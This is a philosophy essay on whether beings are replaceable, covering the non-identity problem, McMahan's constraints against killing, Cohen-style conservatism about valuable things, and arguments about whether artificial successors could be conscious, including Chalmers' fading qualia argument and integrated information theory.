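Singer uses two cases from Parfit to support the view that merely conscious beings are replaceable. One woman is three months pregnant, and the fetus has a defect that a harmless pill would cure. Another woman is about to conceive, and her child will have the same defect unless she waits three months. The first woman doesn't take the pill, and the second doesn't wait. Only the first woman's child can complain that her mother made her worse off, because the second woman would have had a different child if she had waited (the non-identity problem). Yet the two women seem to have acted equally wrongly. Singer infers that we should give weight to the interests of beings who will exist only if we create them, and he sees this as a step towards accepting replacement.

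The step needs more argument than it seems to. In the second woman's case, one child will exist whatever she does, so she faces what Parfit calls a *same-number choice*. Killing an animal and creating another is a *different-number choice*, one that affects how many individuals ever exist, because the alternative is to let the first animal live and not create another.

McMahan uses simple figures to show that intuitions about the two sorts of choice differ. Suppose you can save a 60-year-old, who will then live to 80, or cause a person who will live to 80 to exist instead of a different person who would live only to 60. Each option adds 20 years of good life, and Parfit thinks the reasons for them are equally strong. Now suppose you can save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create an additional person who will live to 60. Each option adds 60 years of good life, but it is hard to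 believe that you have as much reason to create someone as to save the 20-year-old. Parfit never claimed that you do, or even inferred from his view of same-number choices that we have any reason to create a happy person rather than nobody.

Parfit's cases are also hard to reconcile with the rest of Singer's view. In a 2012 paper, McMahan retells Parfit's example of two medical programmes, one of which has to close. Closing either would mean that 1,000 children have a disability. One programme treats fetuses, so closing it would be worse for 1,000 particular children. The other tests couples before they conceive, so closing it would be worse for nobody, because different children would be born. Many people think it makes no difference which programme closes. If they are right, then when the same number of people will exist either way, benefiting a particular individual counts for no more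 than creating a better-off person instead of a worse-off one. But Singer's way of protecting persons requires that satisfying someone's existing preference count for more.

Case 1 differs from the second woman's choice, even if the headcount stays at 200, because someone takes 40 years from each of 100 people. The second woman can wait without taking anything from anyone.

### What McMahan puts in place of the debit view

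McMahan nonetheless thinks some individuals are replaceable, including some human beings. Many people believe that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make the child's life short and of poor quality, the woman has a moral reason to end the pregnancy and conceive another child. Anyone who believes this accepts one kind of replacement.

His explanation rests on the strength of an individual's interest in its own future, which depends on how good that future would be and how closely the individual is psychologically connected to its later self. A memory connects you to an earlier experience, an intention connects you to the act that carries it out, and a belief or character trait connects you to your later self if it lasts. The 1992 paper adds that losing a future good is worse if you already wanted it.

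The same paper describes a creature with none of these connections. It has just enough short-term memory to see the second hand of a clock move. It forms no intentions and has no character, but almost all its experiences are extremely pleasant. If it died and a similar creature began to have the same sort of experiences, little would be lost, since none of the first creature's experiences was connected to the next one. It is nearly accurate to picture such a creature as a place where pleasure happens.

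A newborn infant is only slightly better connected to its future than this, but McMahan still grants it some interest in that future. He borrows another thought experiment from Williams, in which you learn that all your memories, beliefs and desires will be erased over the next hour, and that someone will then torture your body while your brain remains conscious. It seems rational to be afraid. Continuity of consciousness alone therefore gives an individual some stake in its future. Killing an infant would frustrate a weak interest of the infant's own, which is more than the impersonal loss Singer describes.

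Persons are normally far more closely connected to their futures than nonpersons are, and their futures usually contain more good. McMahan adds that there is a stronger reason to give someone a benefit in which they have an interest than to produce the same benefit by creating somebody. Together these claims imply that killing a person to make room for one better-off person is almost always wrong. For the sake of argument, McMahan uses Singer's term "impersonal" for the reason to create a happy individual, though he prefers "wide individual-affecting".

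They fail when the numbers are large enough. However strong the reason not to kill Anna, its strength is finite, and each happy newcomer adds a little to the case for killing her. If her death were necessary for enough better lives, the sum would favour killing her. This is among McMahan's reasons for rejecting utilitarianism altogether. The only utilitarian theory that avoids the result is the narrow individual-affecting one, which he has already rejected.

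He therefore adds *deontological constraints*, moral limits on what we may do to someone even when doing it would produce more good. One such constraint forbids killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. Its strength varies with the victim's moral status, which he thinks depends on psychological capacities, so it protects persons far more than infants or hens. He does not regard any constraint as absolute. Replacing a person might in principle be permissible in sufficiently extreme conditions, and McMahan is content if this never happens in practice. He accepts the constraints because, as far as he can see, nothing weaker would be enough, and his paper does not derive them from anything deeper.

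### How much extra weight the living would need

The 100 people show what priority for existing individuals can achieve without constraints. Let each unit of well-being that goes to someone who already exists count *w* times, and each unit that goes to someone not yet created count once. (McMahan gives no figure for *w*, so the numbers are only illustrative.) No replacement then scores 20,000*w* + 20,000, because only half of its 40,000 units go to people who already exist, and Case 1 scores 48,000. Keeping the people alive wins if

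20,000*w* + 20,000 > 48,000,

which means that *w* must be greater than 1.4. If people's interests in their later years are weaker because they are less connected to them, *w* has to be larger. A discount of a fifth on the 20,000 would raise the threshold to 1.75.

At *w* = 2 the calculation favors the people by 60,000 to 48,000, but it doesn't limit the number of successors. Each successor contributes 480 units over 80 years, so 125 of them would produce a tie, and 200 would produce 96,000 and reverse the result. To favor the people again, *w* would have to be above 3.8 with 200 successors and above 23 with 1,000. Enough successors can outweigh the people at any fixed weight, which is why McMahan thinks that priority is not enough and that there must be a constraint against the killing itself.

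In Case 2, the generational replacement, the people's 20,000 units appear in both outcomes:

| Value of *w* | No replacement | Case 1: killing and replacing | Case 2: generational replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 48,000 | 44,000 |
| 1.4 | 48,000 | 48,000 | 52,000 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 48,000 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 220,000 | 48,000 | 224,000 |

Case 2 is exactly 4,000 units better than no replacement, however heavily we weight the living. The constraint against killing doesn't apply, because nobody kills anyone. Case 2 is also a same-number choice, since 100 newcomers will exist in both outcomes. Parfit's reasoning about the second woman therefore counts in favour of the successors here, although it fails to support Case 1. The debit view doesn't count against the successors, because they and human children would both bring desires that nobody has yet.

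The objections to replacing persons are therefore strongest where replacement involves killing, and they have little force against generational replacement. They would have more force if the people now alive minded having no human successors. At *w* = 2, a loss of half a unit a year for each of the 100 would cancel the successors' advantage, and a larger loss would make it better not to replace them. Sterilising the 100 against their will would harm them, and McMahan's constraints would apply again. But if everyone alive were content with the arrangement, an objection to it would have to rest on something other than a loss to any of them.

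## Reasons to preserve an existing thing rather than its value

Such an objection might point to the valuable things that would disappear, whether or not their disappearance made anyone alive worse off. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes and begins to defend a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. A *conservative reason* is a reason of this kind for keeping a thing. G. A. Cohen was a socialist political philosopher, and his conservatism concerns statues, colleges and customs more than electoral politics.

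### Three ways to hold on to something

Cohen separates three ideas. You can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, not only for the value in it. You can value something because of its special relation to you. And you can accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything to your own aims.

One of Cohen's favourite examples of the first idea is All Souls, his own college at Oxford. Sass writes in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that Cohen thinks All Souls would be justified in refusing at least some changes to its rather insular traditions, even if the changes would bring it closer to the standards of a modern research university.

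In another example, someone happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to produce a slightly better one. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's charge that this person treats the old statue as having had "the merely instrumental value of being a vessel of aesthetic value". This is the same complaint about fungibility, applied to a statue instead of a person.

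Cohen supports the charge by noting that you can decide to value a thing until something better comes along, but you can't decide to *cherish* it on those terms, although you may correctly predict that you will stop cherishing it then. If things with final value are worth cherishing, their destruction must be worth regretting. But a person who cares only about total value has nothing to regret as long as the replacement is good enough.

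The second idea also applies to things with no great value of their own. Cohen was fond of an old pencil eraser, though he did not think it was a particularly good one.

He says less about the third idea. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) quotes him as calling an attitude of universal mastery over everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". His example is a man who slowly replaces the fleshly parts of his body with artificial ones. Minsky looked forward to this kind of replacement, so the two disagree about a case that both had in mind.

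### Caring about a thing and keeping it

Nebel sorts the possible principles into three. He calls Cohen's *existential conservatism*: if an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value. (Cohen writes "intrinsic value", but he means value that does not depend on consequences. Nebel rewords this so that the principle also covers things like Princess Diana's dress, which owe their value to their history.)

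Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not merely about the value in them, but he denies that this gives us a reason to keep an existing thing rather than exchange it for an equally valuable one. If you pick up a $10 bill from the pavement just as another flies out of your pocket and reaches the stranger who dropped the first, neither of you has anything to regret, because money is only a means. If Cohen is right, a similar exchange of things with final value should leave something to regret. But if you lose one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another of hers that is just as valuable, it isn't obvious to Nebel that you have more to regret than if both dresses were merely useful. You might care about the dresses themselves, not about some quantity of Diana-related value, and still accept the exchange.

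Samuel Scheffler, a moral philosopher who has developed his own form of conservatism, makes a related point with the example of a painter named Jill. As Quigley retells it, Jill cares about painting new works. She isn't trying to maximise the amount of art in the world, nor is she especially interested in preserving it. She might destroy one of her own paintings to make another that she knows will be worse. Jill is therefore not a conservative, even though she clearly doesn't care only about value.

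Existential conservatism also seems to apply to too many things. A sandcastle or a chalk drawing on a footpath can have final value, and we may be sorry to see it go, but we have no reason to keep it forever. Cohen says it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to disappear. One could add that a sandcastle would lose some of its value if it were permanent. Nebel replies that if we let the sandcastle go to avoid that loss, we are caring about its value rather than the sandcastle itself, which Cohen says we should not do.

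The principle is harder to defend for pleasant sensations. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake and exists while you are having it, so the principle implies that you have reason to keep it even when you could replace it with a slightly more pleasant one. Hardly anyone would accept that. Nebel restricts the example to purely sensory pleasure, since nobody would want to stop enjoying their children's achievements to enjoy a meal a little more.

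His last counterexample is about things that are already gone, such as the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. Suppose we have in its place a forgery by the medieval philosopher Averroes, good enough to have final value, and we could get the original back only by destroying the forgery. Existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the forgery, because it exists and the original doesn't. Nebel thinks our loyalty should be to Aristotle's book. Similarly, if All Souls became a Christian rock label and someone could immediately reverse the change, Cohen would presumably want it reversed, but his principle would give him some reason to preserve the label.

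As Nebel says, these cases show that the principle needs limits and an explanation, not that it is false. In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), O'Brien also argues that our judgments about Cohen's own examples fail to favour his thesis over ordinary views about value, but then proposes a test that might, which compares two histories. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it ceases to exist. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both histories but is destroyed only in the first. Anyone who prefers the second, for no selfish reason, has a conservative intuition that the amount of value cannot explain. Quigley grants that the intuition may be genuine but doubts that anything so abstract explains why people resist swapping the things they have. He may be right to doubt this, since being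 indifferent between the two histories would hardly seem insane.

### Keeping what we value

On Scheffler's own view, which Nebel calls *attitudinal conservatism*, valuing something, such as a friendship, partly means seeing yourself as having reasons to look after it. If it really is worth valuing, you do have those reasons, so you have reason to preserve it even when you could replace it with something equal or better.

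Attachment explains the preference for what already exists. Valuing a thing involves attachment, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody is acquainted with what has never existed. You may know that you would love the new statue as much as the old one, but you don't love it yet. Pleasant sensations are also less of a problem, because we don't become attached to particular ones. We may be attached to a type of pleasure, and Nebel thinks it would be a pity if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure, even if they gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure.

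The view leaves out things that we ourselves don't value. Nebel says he doesn't value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or your children, but has some reason not to let anyone destroy them. One answer is that their loss would harm the people who do value them. Nebel replies with a case in which you lose something you love but come to love its replacement more, so that you end up barely better off overall. He thinks he should still prevent the loss if he easily can. Things that nobody has come across, such as remote planets or untouched wilderness, might also be worth preserving, even though no one can be attached to them.

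Quigley defends a looser version of attitudinal conservatism. He isn't much troubled by remote planets, because he wants to explain a disposition that almost everybody has, and most people don't have it toward distant things. He adds that many people with the ordinary disposition happily eat factory-farmed pigs, which have a far stronger claim than planets to matter for their own sakes. His account is based on familiarity, which people build up by living with something and paying attention to it. Losing a familiar thing hurts, and he thinks this hurt matters morally.

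You can still be intimately familiar with your childhood home after it has been torn down, which is why you might want it back, and why you might want it less as the years pass. Quigley thinks that familiarity explains the desire to restore things better than Nebel's theory does. He points out that the replacements in Nebel's examples are worse than the originals, so we would naturally want the originals. The difficult case is an altered All Souls that is just as good as the old one.

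Quigley also asks why we shouldn't try to get rid of such attachments if they stop us from choosing what is best. He draws his answer from Cohen's third idea. People who are always looking for something better, including a better spouse, tend to be miserable, so it is good for us to take much of our lives as given. On this account, a conservative need not oppose maximising value, because the total can include both the pain of losing attachments and the benefits of forming them.

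### What is good for the thing itself

Nebel introduces his own principle by explaining why it is a mistake to care only about value. G. E. Moore thought of goodness as a single property that can occur in different places, including people's lives. Nebel compares this to mass. Replacing a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object loses no mass. If people were containers of goodness in the way that objects have mass, replacing one person with an equally good substitute would lose nothing either.

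He distinguishes two other kinds of value. A thing has *status-value* if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as Kantians think people are. The good *of* a person or thing is how well events go for it. If something has status-value, we have reason to want events to go well for it. This implies *object-affecting conservatism*, the view that if a thing with status-value would be better off surviving, we have a reason to keep it, even if we could replace it with something no less worth caring about.

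The principle applies most easily to people. Anna's life would usually be better as a whole if it continued, so we have reason to keep her alive for her own sake. But if existing cannot be better for anyone than never existing, as Nebel assumes, we have no reason to create Ben for his own sake.

The principle also avoids many of the counterexamples. Pleasure is worth wanting for the sake of whoever feels it, but nothing is good *for a pleasure*, so we can replace one pleasure with a better one. A chalk drawing may be better off if nobody wipes it away early, but no better off if it lasts forever. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but the party isn't worth caring about for its own sake, so we have no reason to preserve it.

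How far the principle extends beyond people depends on what else can be benefited or harmed. Nebel is inclined to include ecosystems, works of art and friendships. He says that chipping pieces off a sculpture is bad for it, and that grinding it up is worse for it. But he does not insist on this, and if only sentient beings can be benefited or harmed, the principle is much narrower. The explanation also risks being circular. If "bad for the sculpture" means only that the sculpture stops existing in the form its maker intended, calling its destruction bad for it adds little to the conviction that we ought to keep it. The explanation does not have this weakness when applied to people, because we know independently what a person loses by dying.

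Nebel offers a sufficient condition for having a conservative reason, not a necessary one. He allows that attitudinal conservatism might also be true, or that our wish to preserve things that have no good of their own might be unjustified.

### Putting history into the sum

A consequentialist, who judges acts by how much value results, may say that none of these principles is necessary. Perhaps we want to keep the old statue because it is more valuable than the new one. Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher, has used the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation to show that a thing's relation to past events can add to its final value. A new pen might write better, but it lacks that history. All Souls' traditions might have final value because they are old, as well as instrumental value because they keep up the fellows' morale. We can add these values and keep the traditions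 if the total exceeds the value of what would replace them.

Sass takes this reply seriously. It accounts for many of Cohen's cases and gives a simple answer about when to stop preserving something, which Cohen does not. Stipulating that a new building is slightly more valuable than a historic one doesn't help the conservative much, because the consequentialist can say that anyone who wants to keep the old building hasn't really accepted the stipulation and still thinks the old one is more valuable.

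Sass therefore looks for cases where our reason to preserve a thing is stronger than our reason to create it. Suppose a town can keep its cathedral or pull it down for a theme park. Many people would keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and must choose which of the two to build. The new cathedral would eventually acquire the same historical significance, and permit delays would keep the theme park from opening until then. Choosing the theme park seems much more reasonable in this case. Sass finds the contrast even starker with a war memorial. Demolishing one for a theme park is grossly disrespectful to the dead, but a town without one might reasonably decide to build the theme park and a smaller memorial.

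He illustrates the pattern with numbers:

| | Weight of the reason to preserve it | Weight of the reason to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Older thing | 98 | 90 |
| Replacement | 95 | 95 |

If a thing's value corresponds to our reason to create it, the replacement is better by 5 (95 to 90). If value corresponds to the average of our reasons to create and to preserve the thing, the replacement is better by 1 (95 to 94). In both cases we should keep the older thing, although it is less valuable, because our reason to preserve it is stronger (98 to 95). A consequentialist could avoid this result by claiming that value corresponds only to our reasons for preserving things. Sass finds that unintuitive, since consequentialists usually care about what to bring about.

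They could also claim that existence itself adds value. That seems odd, and it is hard to see why existence should add value to cathedrals but not to theme parks or states of happiness. Sass's own explanation is that we owe respect to a cultural and historical heritage. We show this respect mainly by looking after what is already part of the heritage, not by making as many new things as possible that will later become part of it.

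Sass's argument depends on the intuitions about the cathedral and the memorial, and he acknowledges that a consequentialist can reject them. If they are right, counting historical value in the total explains part of what conservatives care about but leaves out the difference between keeping valuable things and creating them. Sass's conservative claim is also narrower than Cohen's. He defends strong reasons to preserve things that put us in touch with a shared heritage, and he doesn't think every existing thing with final value deserves the same treatment.

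### How much a conservative reason weighs

Cohen called conservatism an expensive taste, because a conservative gives up value to keep valuable things. But he didn't think we should keep them no matter how much value we lose. Sass agrees that if a very historic building stands where a town needs a critical new hospital, the hospital should usually take precedence. Even then, there can be much to regret about losing the building.

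No one has said exactly how large the bias toward existing things should be. When Crooked Timber's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007) quoted an early version of Cohen's paper, one commenter replied with a soup recipe that had detailed instructions for choosing the salt but little about the other ingredients. The joke has a point, because someone who knows only that existing things deserve extra weight can't yet decide whether to keep any of them.

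Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of the same name, writes the bias as a bonus. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the bonus for existing, we should replace the thing only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose the existing thing is worth 10, the bonus is always 3, and two possible replacements are worth 12 and 14. We should refuse the first, which gains only 2, but accept the second, which gains 4. If someone brings in the replacement worth 12 anyway, it now gets the bonus, and we should keep it because moving to 14 would gain only 2. Bader finds it strange that what was a mistake beforehand no longer needs correcting afterwards. The rule also forbids going from 10 to 14 in two steps but permits it in one. In a gradual transformation of humanity, we would have to refuse each small improvement but accept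 the whole change if it came at once.

Bader also objects that the bonus depends on timing. Before the exchange, only the old thing has a bonus, but afterwards the new thing has one too. This implies that we should dread the arrival of successors and then, once they arrive, be glad or at least not sorry that they came. Bader concludes that giving existing things extra value is the wrong way to express the thought that they matter in themselves. He suggests that they have a status we must respect, and Nebel's principle is one way to develop that suggestion.

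Quigley instead thinks of the bias as a multiplier, and gives 1.2 as a moderate example. For the 100 people, a multiplier of 1.2 adds the same fifth of a unit that made killing and replacing tie with generational replacement, so it would not protect them against happier successors.

### What the three principles imply about successors

The principles differ most over practices and institutions, and least over people who do not yet exist:

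| | People now alive | Practices and institutions | Humans not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | Reason to preserve them | Reason to preserve any with final value | Reason only if they will exist whatever we do |
| Attitudinal | Reason to preserve those we value | Reason to preserve those we value | No reason, since we are not acquainted with them |
| Object-affecting | Reason to preserve them for their own sakes | Reason only if a practice has status-value and a good of its own | No reason to create them |

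All three principles count against killing the 100 people in Case 1, although attitudinal conservatism does so less directly for a recluse whom nobody else knows, because the reason may have to come from his own attachment to his life. In Case 2 everyone lives out their life, so the principles add no reason on behalf of the people now alive, unless the change would destroy something those people value.

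What it would destroy depends on the successors. A choir, a language or a college can outlast all of its current members, and already does so every few generations. If successors kept up the choir and went on speaking the language, a conservative who cared about these things might have no complaint. All Souls with artificial fellows might still be All Souls, or it might be as different as the Christian rock label. Conservative reasons therefore tell us to prefer successors who would continue what we have to successors who would start afresh. They favour human children only where a practice cannot continue without humans. (Johann Frick would add humanity itself to the things with final value, which would change the picture considerably.)

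Sass's idea of a shared heritage has a similar result. He points out that people would still regard the destruction of the Pyramids as a great tragedy, even though the civilisation that built them disappeared long ago. Successors could look after human things in the same spirit. But he also thinks we may have stronger reasons to preserve a burial site when the culture that holds it sacred still exists. If successors maintained a cathedral as a curiosity when nobody was left to worship there, it might have lost part of what made it worth keeping.

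Successors who let a practice die may still bring enough good to outweigh the loss. Case 2 is 4,000 units better than no replacement. If human children would keep up the choir and the college and successors wouldn't, the objection succeeds only if losing both, including any conservative bonus, is a loss of more than 4,000 units. If the successors had 7 units a year instead of 6, the loss would have to be more than 8,000.

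These principles help unborn humans least. Cohen didn't restrict his view to what exists now. As Bader reads him, the bias also covers future things that will exist whatever we choose. If human births will certainly continue for another ten years, the children born in that time already have some claim on a conservative, and we should not plan to replace them later. But in Case 2 our choice determines whether the human children will exist at all, so none of them meets this condition. *Some* group of 100 newcomers will exist whatever we choose, but Bader objects that, in cases like this, Cohen's bias can apply only to a slot that someone will fill. Successors would fill it as well as human children would.

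Scheffler's requirement of acquaintance rules out attachment to particular unborn people, although he argues separately for caring about future generations. Nebel's principle rules out a reason to create such people for their own sakes. Sass's asymmetry doesn't favour human children over successors either, because both would have to be created, and only the heritage they might carry on already exists to be preserved.

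Quigley comes closest to an exception, since he allows that people can be attached to something that has never existed if they have imagined it in enough detail. Someone who has spent years designing a dream home has a special claim to *that* house, even if another would be slightly better and they would come to like it. A couple who have long prepared for a child might be attached to their hopes in the same way, and so might a community that expects its grandchildren to take over the farms. These attachments would give the living a reason to want human children, but it would be for the sake of people who already exist, and its strength would depend on how many of them felt that way.

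Cohen's third idea may be more useful here. Someone who gives up having human children because designed minds would be better could be accused of taking nothing as given, not even what sort of beings come after us. This accusation could hold even if no particular child was wronged. But Cohen only sketches the idea. Quigley fills it in with the claim that constant striving makes us unhappy, which is about the contentment of people now alive. That would not explain why perfectly content successors should regret that we made them.

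## Consciousness and joy in other minds

Contentment looks easier to carry over to successors than the other goods people hope to find in them. Few people care which pleasant sensation they have, and Nebel's case of the slightly better sensation suggests they are right not to. Joy is more complicated, because people value it in different ways and much of it is joy about something.

### Which joys could stand in for which

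Someone who says that joy matters might only want there to be some joy in the world. One joyful successor would then be enough, and a million more would add nothing. Most people think that each instance of joy counts, so two are better than one, but they treat the instances as interchangeable.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) count experiences this way in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims. They suggest that running the same program twice produces "twice as much" conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal, even though the two experiences are exactly alike. If only the type mattered, the second run would add nothing of value. The figures for the 100 people also count tokens, since they include every unit of well-being, whoever enjoys it.

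Suppose Maya qualifies as a nurse after failing the exam twice, and her father is overjoyed. Someone offers him a drug that would replace this joy with a stronger pleasure, like that of a very good bath. Even if he knows how good that pleasure would be, he has reason to refuse, because his joy is about Maya. If he felt nothing at her news and instead felt pleasure about nothing in particular, he would be failing to respond to something that deserved a response.

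Successors could sometimes make up for joys like that of Maya's father. A successor could be overjoyed at its own child's success, which would be the same type of joy directed at somebody else. That joy would not be a substitute for him, but in Case 2, the generational replacement, he doesn't have to accept one. He keeps his own joy for as long as he lives, and it would have ended with him even if human children had come next. In Case 1, the killing cuts his joy short, and no successor's joy is about Maya.

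The example does count against successors whose joy is about nothing. Imagine 100 minds that feel steady bliss and never notice one another. If units measure only how good minds feel, these minds could score 6 units a year, the same as successors who raise children and celebrate exam results. Anyone who thinks joy should have a suitable object will want to score the blissful minds lower.

### A good in itself, and a condition of other goods

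Frankena counted consciousness among the final goods. Consciousness here means *phenomenal consciousness*, which an individual has if there is something it is like to be that individual. To judge whether it is good in itself, we have to consider it without everything that usually accompanies it. Suppose a creature wakes for an hour, sees an even grey field, feels neither bored nor comfortable, and then ceases to exist. If consciousness is good in itself, that hour made the world slightly better. It is hard to feel strongly about this either way. Agony is also conscious, so adding consciousness to the world does not always improve it.

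A more familiar reason to care about consciousness is that other goods depend on it. Nobody can enjoy anything without feeling something. Some people go further and hold that nothing has final value without consciousness. Their best-known image is the "Disneyland with no children" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on the planet today, but with no being who is conscious or whose welfare has moral significance. It would produce economic miracles, but nobody would be there to benefit.

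Bostrom's theme park image is effective, but it shows less than it seems to. A theme park exists to amuse visitors, so it is wasted if none can come, but a proof or a discovery may not be wasted in the same way. Bostrom also stipulates that nobody's welfare matters, which is a separate condition from nobody being conscious. Someone who thinks that unconscious agents can fare well or badly will deny that a society of such agents must fit his description.

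Suppose an unconscious machine proves a difficult theorem, and nobody will read the proof. If achievement means doing something hard and worthwhile through skill, the machine seems to have achieved something. If knowledge means having accurate, well-supported information and being able to use it, the machine also has knowledge. So anyone who thinks achievement and knowledge are valuable for their own sake, without further conditions, should accept that unconscious successors would have part of what matters.

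One reply is that these words mean something different when we apply them to such a machine. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on assessing machine consciousness, borrow a distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers. A system's behaviour can establish that it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", but behaviour alone can't establish that these are genuine. If achievement requires getting something you genuinely wanted, perhaps the machine has only a quasi-achievement. But this reply works only if genuine wanting requires consciousness, which a defender of unconscious achievement will dispute.

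Suppose unconscious probes map every star, and the maps then decay unread. If the maps had been wrong, it is hard to see who would have been worse off. This suggests that accurate maps are useful rather than good in themselves. But an astronomer who enjoys her discoveries does seem better off if they are real than if she is deluded and enjoys them just as much, so knowledge apparently adds something to her life beyond the pleasure.

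Both judgments can be right if knowledge has final value only when it belongs to someone conscious. Suppose the astronomer's pleasure is worth 4 and her knowledge 2. On this view, the probes' knowledge is worth 0, but it would be worth 2 if knowledge were good unconditionally.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

If so much depends on consciousness, we need to know whether successors could have it. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a principle that implies they could: any *functional isomorph* of a conscious being has exactly the same experiences. (*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) A system's *functional organisation* is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail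 to determine how they would behave in any situation, and are in corresponding states.

He argues for this by supposing the opposite and following it through:

1. Suppose that Chalmers has a functional isomorph, Robot, who is made of silicon chips and feels nothing.
2. There is then a series of possible systems between Chalmers and Robot. At each step a chip takes over from another neuron and does exactly what that neuron did for its neighbours, so the organisation never changes.
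3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly. One chip would have to extinguish a whole field of experience, and the laws of nature would have to contain a jump unlike any we know of.
5. It is also very unlikely to fade. Halfway along the series would be someone, whom Chalmers calls Joe, watching a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and has a mild twinge where Chalmers has a throbbing headache. He is rational and attentive, yet he sincerely insists that the red is vivid and his head is pounding.
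6. Robot is therefore probably conscious after all.

The series resembles the operation Moravec imagined, but the argument addresses only whether the result is conscious, not whether the patient has survived. Chalmers offers it as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Performing the operation wouldn't settle much, because an isomorph would report that nothing had changed even if something had.

Most of the controversy is about Joe. The philosopher John Searle suggests that someone like Joe might realise he was going blind and be horrified to hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that a belief must correspond to something in a system's workings. Joe's workings match those of a man enjoying a basketball game, so nothing in them could correspond to horror. Some real patients deny that they are blind, but Chalmers thinks their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's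 is as good as Chalmers's own.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an isomorph feels something. When an isomorph of Maya's father said that he was overjoyed, he might be feeling something other than joy. Chalmers uses another thought experiment to address this possibility. Surgeons install a silicon copy of a small part of his brain beside the original, with a switch between them. If the silicon part produced blue experiences where the original produced red ones, his experience of an apple would change colour every time someone flipped the switch, but he would notice nothing. He finds this absurd, and concludes that isomorphs have the same kinds of experiences as we do. However, Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers has since come to regard the argument about fading as stronger, so the case for successors' joy relies on the argument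 in which he has less confidence.

### Whether consciousness needs a living brain

Perhaps no chip could do everything a neuron does. In the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in living cells. The brain depends on many of ATP's properties, so replacing it with another molecule might soon require redesigning the whole system. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) makes the related claim that complex functions such as consciousness place tighter constraints on their material than simpler functions do.

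As Mogensen points out, this would not refute Chalmers, whose principle concerns only what silicon isomorphs would experience if they could exist. Carlsmith doesn't think it shows that biology is special either. He imagines opening your head and finding a computer made of gold, then running the same algorithm on a computer made of silver. It would be strange to call only the gold one conscious, since no step in the algorithm depends on the computer being gold. But the difficulty does limit what the argument can show about successors. Artificial minds with a different design from ours would not be our isomorphs, so Chalmers's principle would not apply to them.

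Mogensen's own objection is more direct. Suppose that consciousness just *is* a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is H2O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. The word "brain" is vague, so halfway through the series it may be unclear whether Joe still has one. Mogensen compares Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is unclear whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else.

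Joe's experience could be like that. It is unclear whether he has the original vivid experience, but he clearly has no other. He therefore never sees pale pink, and we can't truly say that any particular chip switched off his experience. On this view, Joe is a borderline case of a conscious person, rather than a conscious person who is wildly wrong about what he feels, and nobody has any record of how well borderline cases judge their own experiences.

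Some philosophers think vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. If they are right, one chip does make the difference. Mogensen argues this is less absurd than it sounds. Suppose you write a sentence about bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright until there is no sentence left.

The case is harder for him if the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first. Joe would then seem to be blind while still hearing the crowd, and again wrong about his experience. Mogensen has to deny this. He proposes that activity in one region of the brain is conscious only as part of a single overall pattern, so Joe has either the whole original experience or none at all, unless it is unclear which. This proposal is controversial, and so is the assumption that consciousness has borderline cases, which Chalmers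 rejects. Mogensen shows that a biological view can survive the argument, but he doesn't try to show that such a view is true.

### Integrated information

Another objection comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*. According to this theory, a system's consciousness depends on how much its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Φ (phi) is the theory's measure of this. Two systems can do the same job but differ in Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the example of three devices that count coins equally well but have different internal causal structures.

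In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied integrated information theory to a small network of on-off units and a basic computer that simulates it. The computer matches the network's function completely, but according to the theory, their experience would not be equivalent. The researchers conclude that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

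*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are, so the objection is not to silicon as such. If the theory is right, successors whose chips had physical connections like those between neurons might feel joy, while successors running as programs on ordinary computers would feel nothing, or nothing much like joy, however joyfully they behaved.

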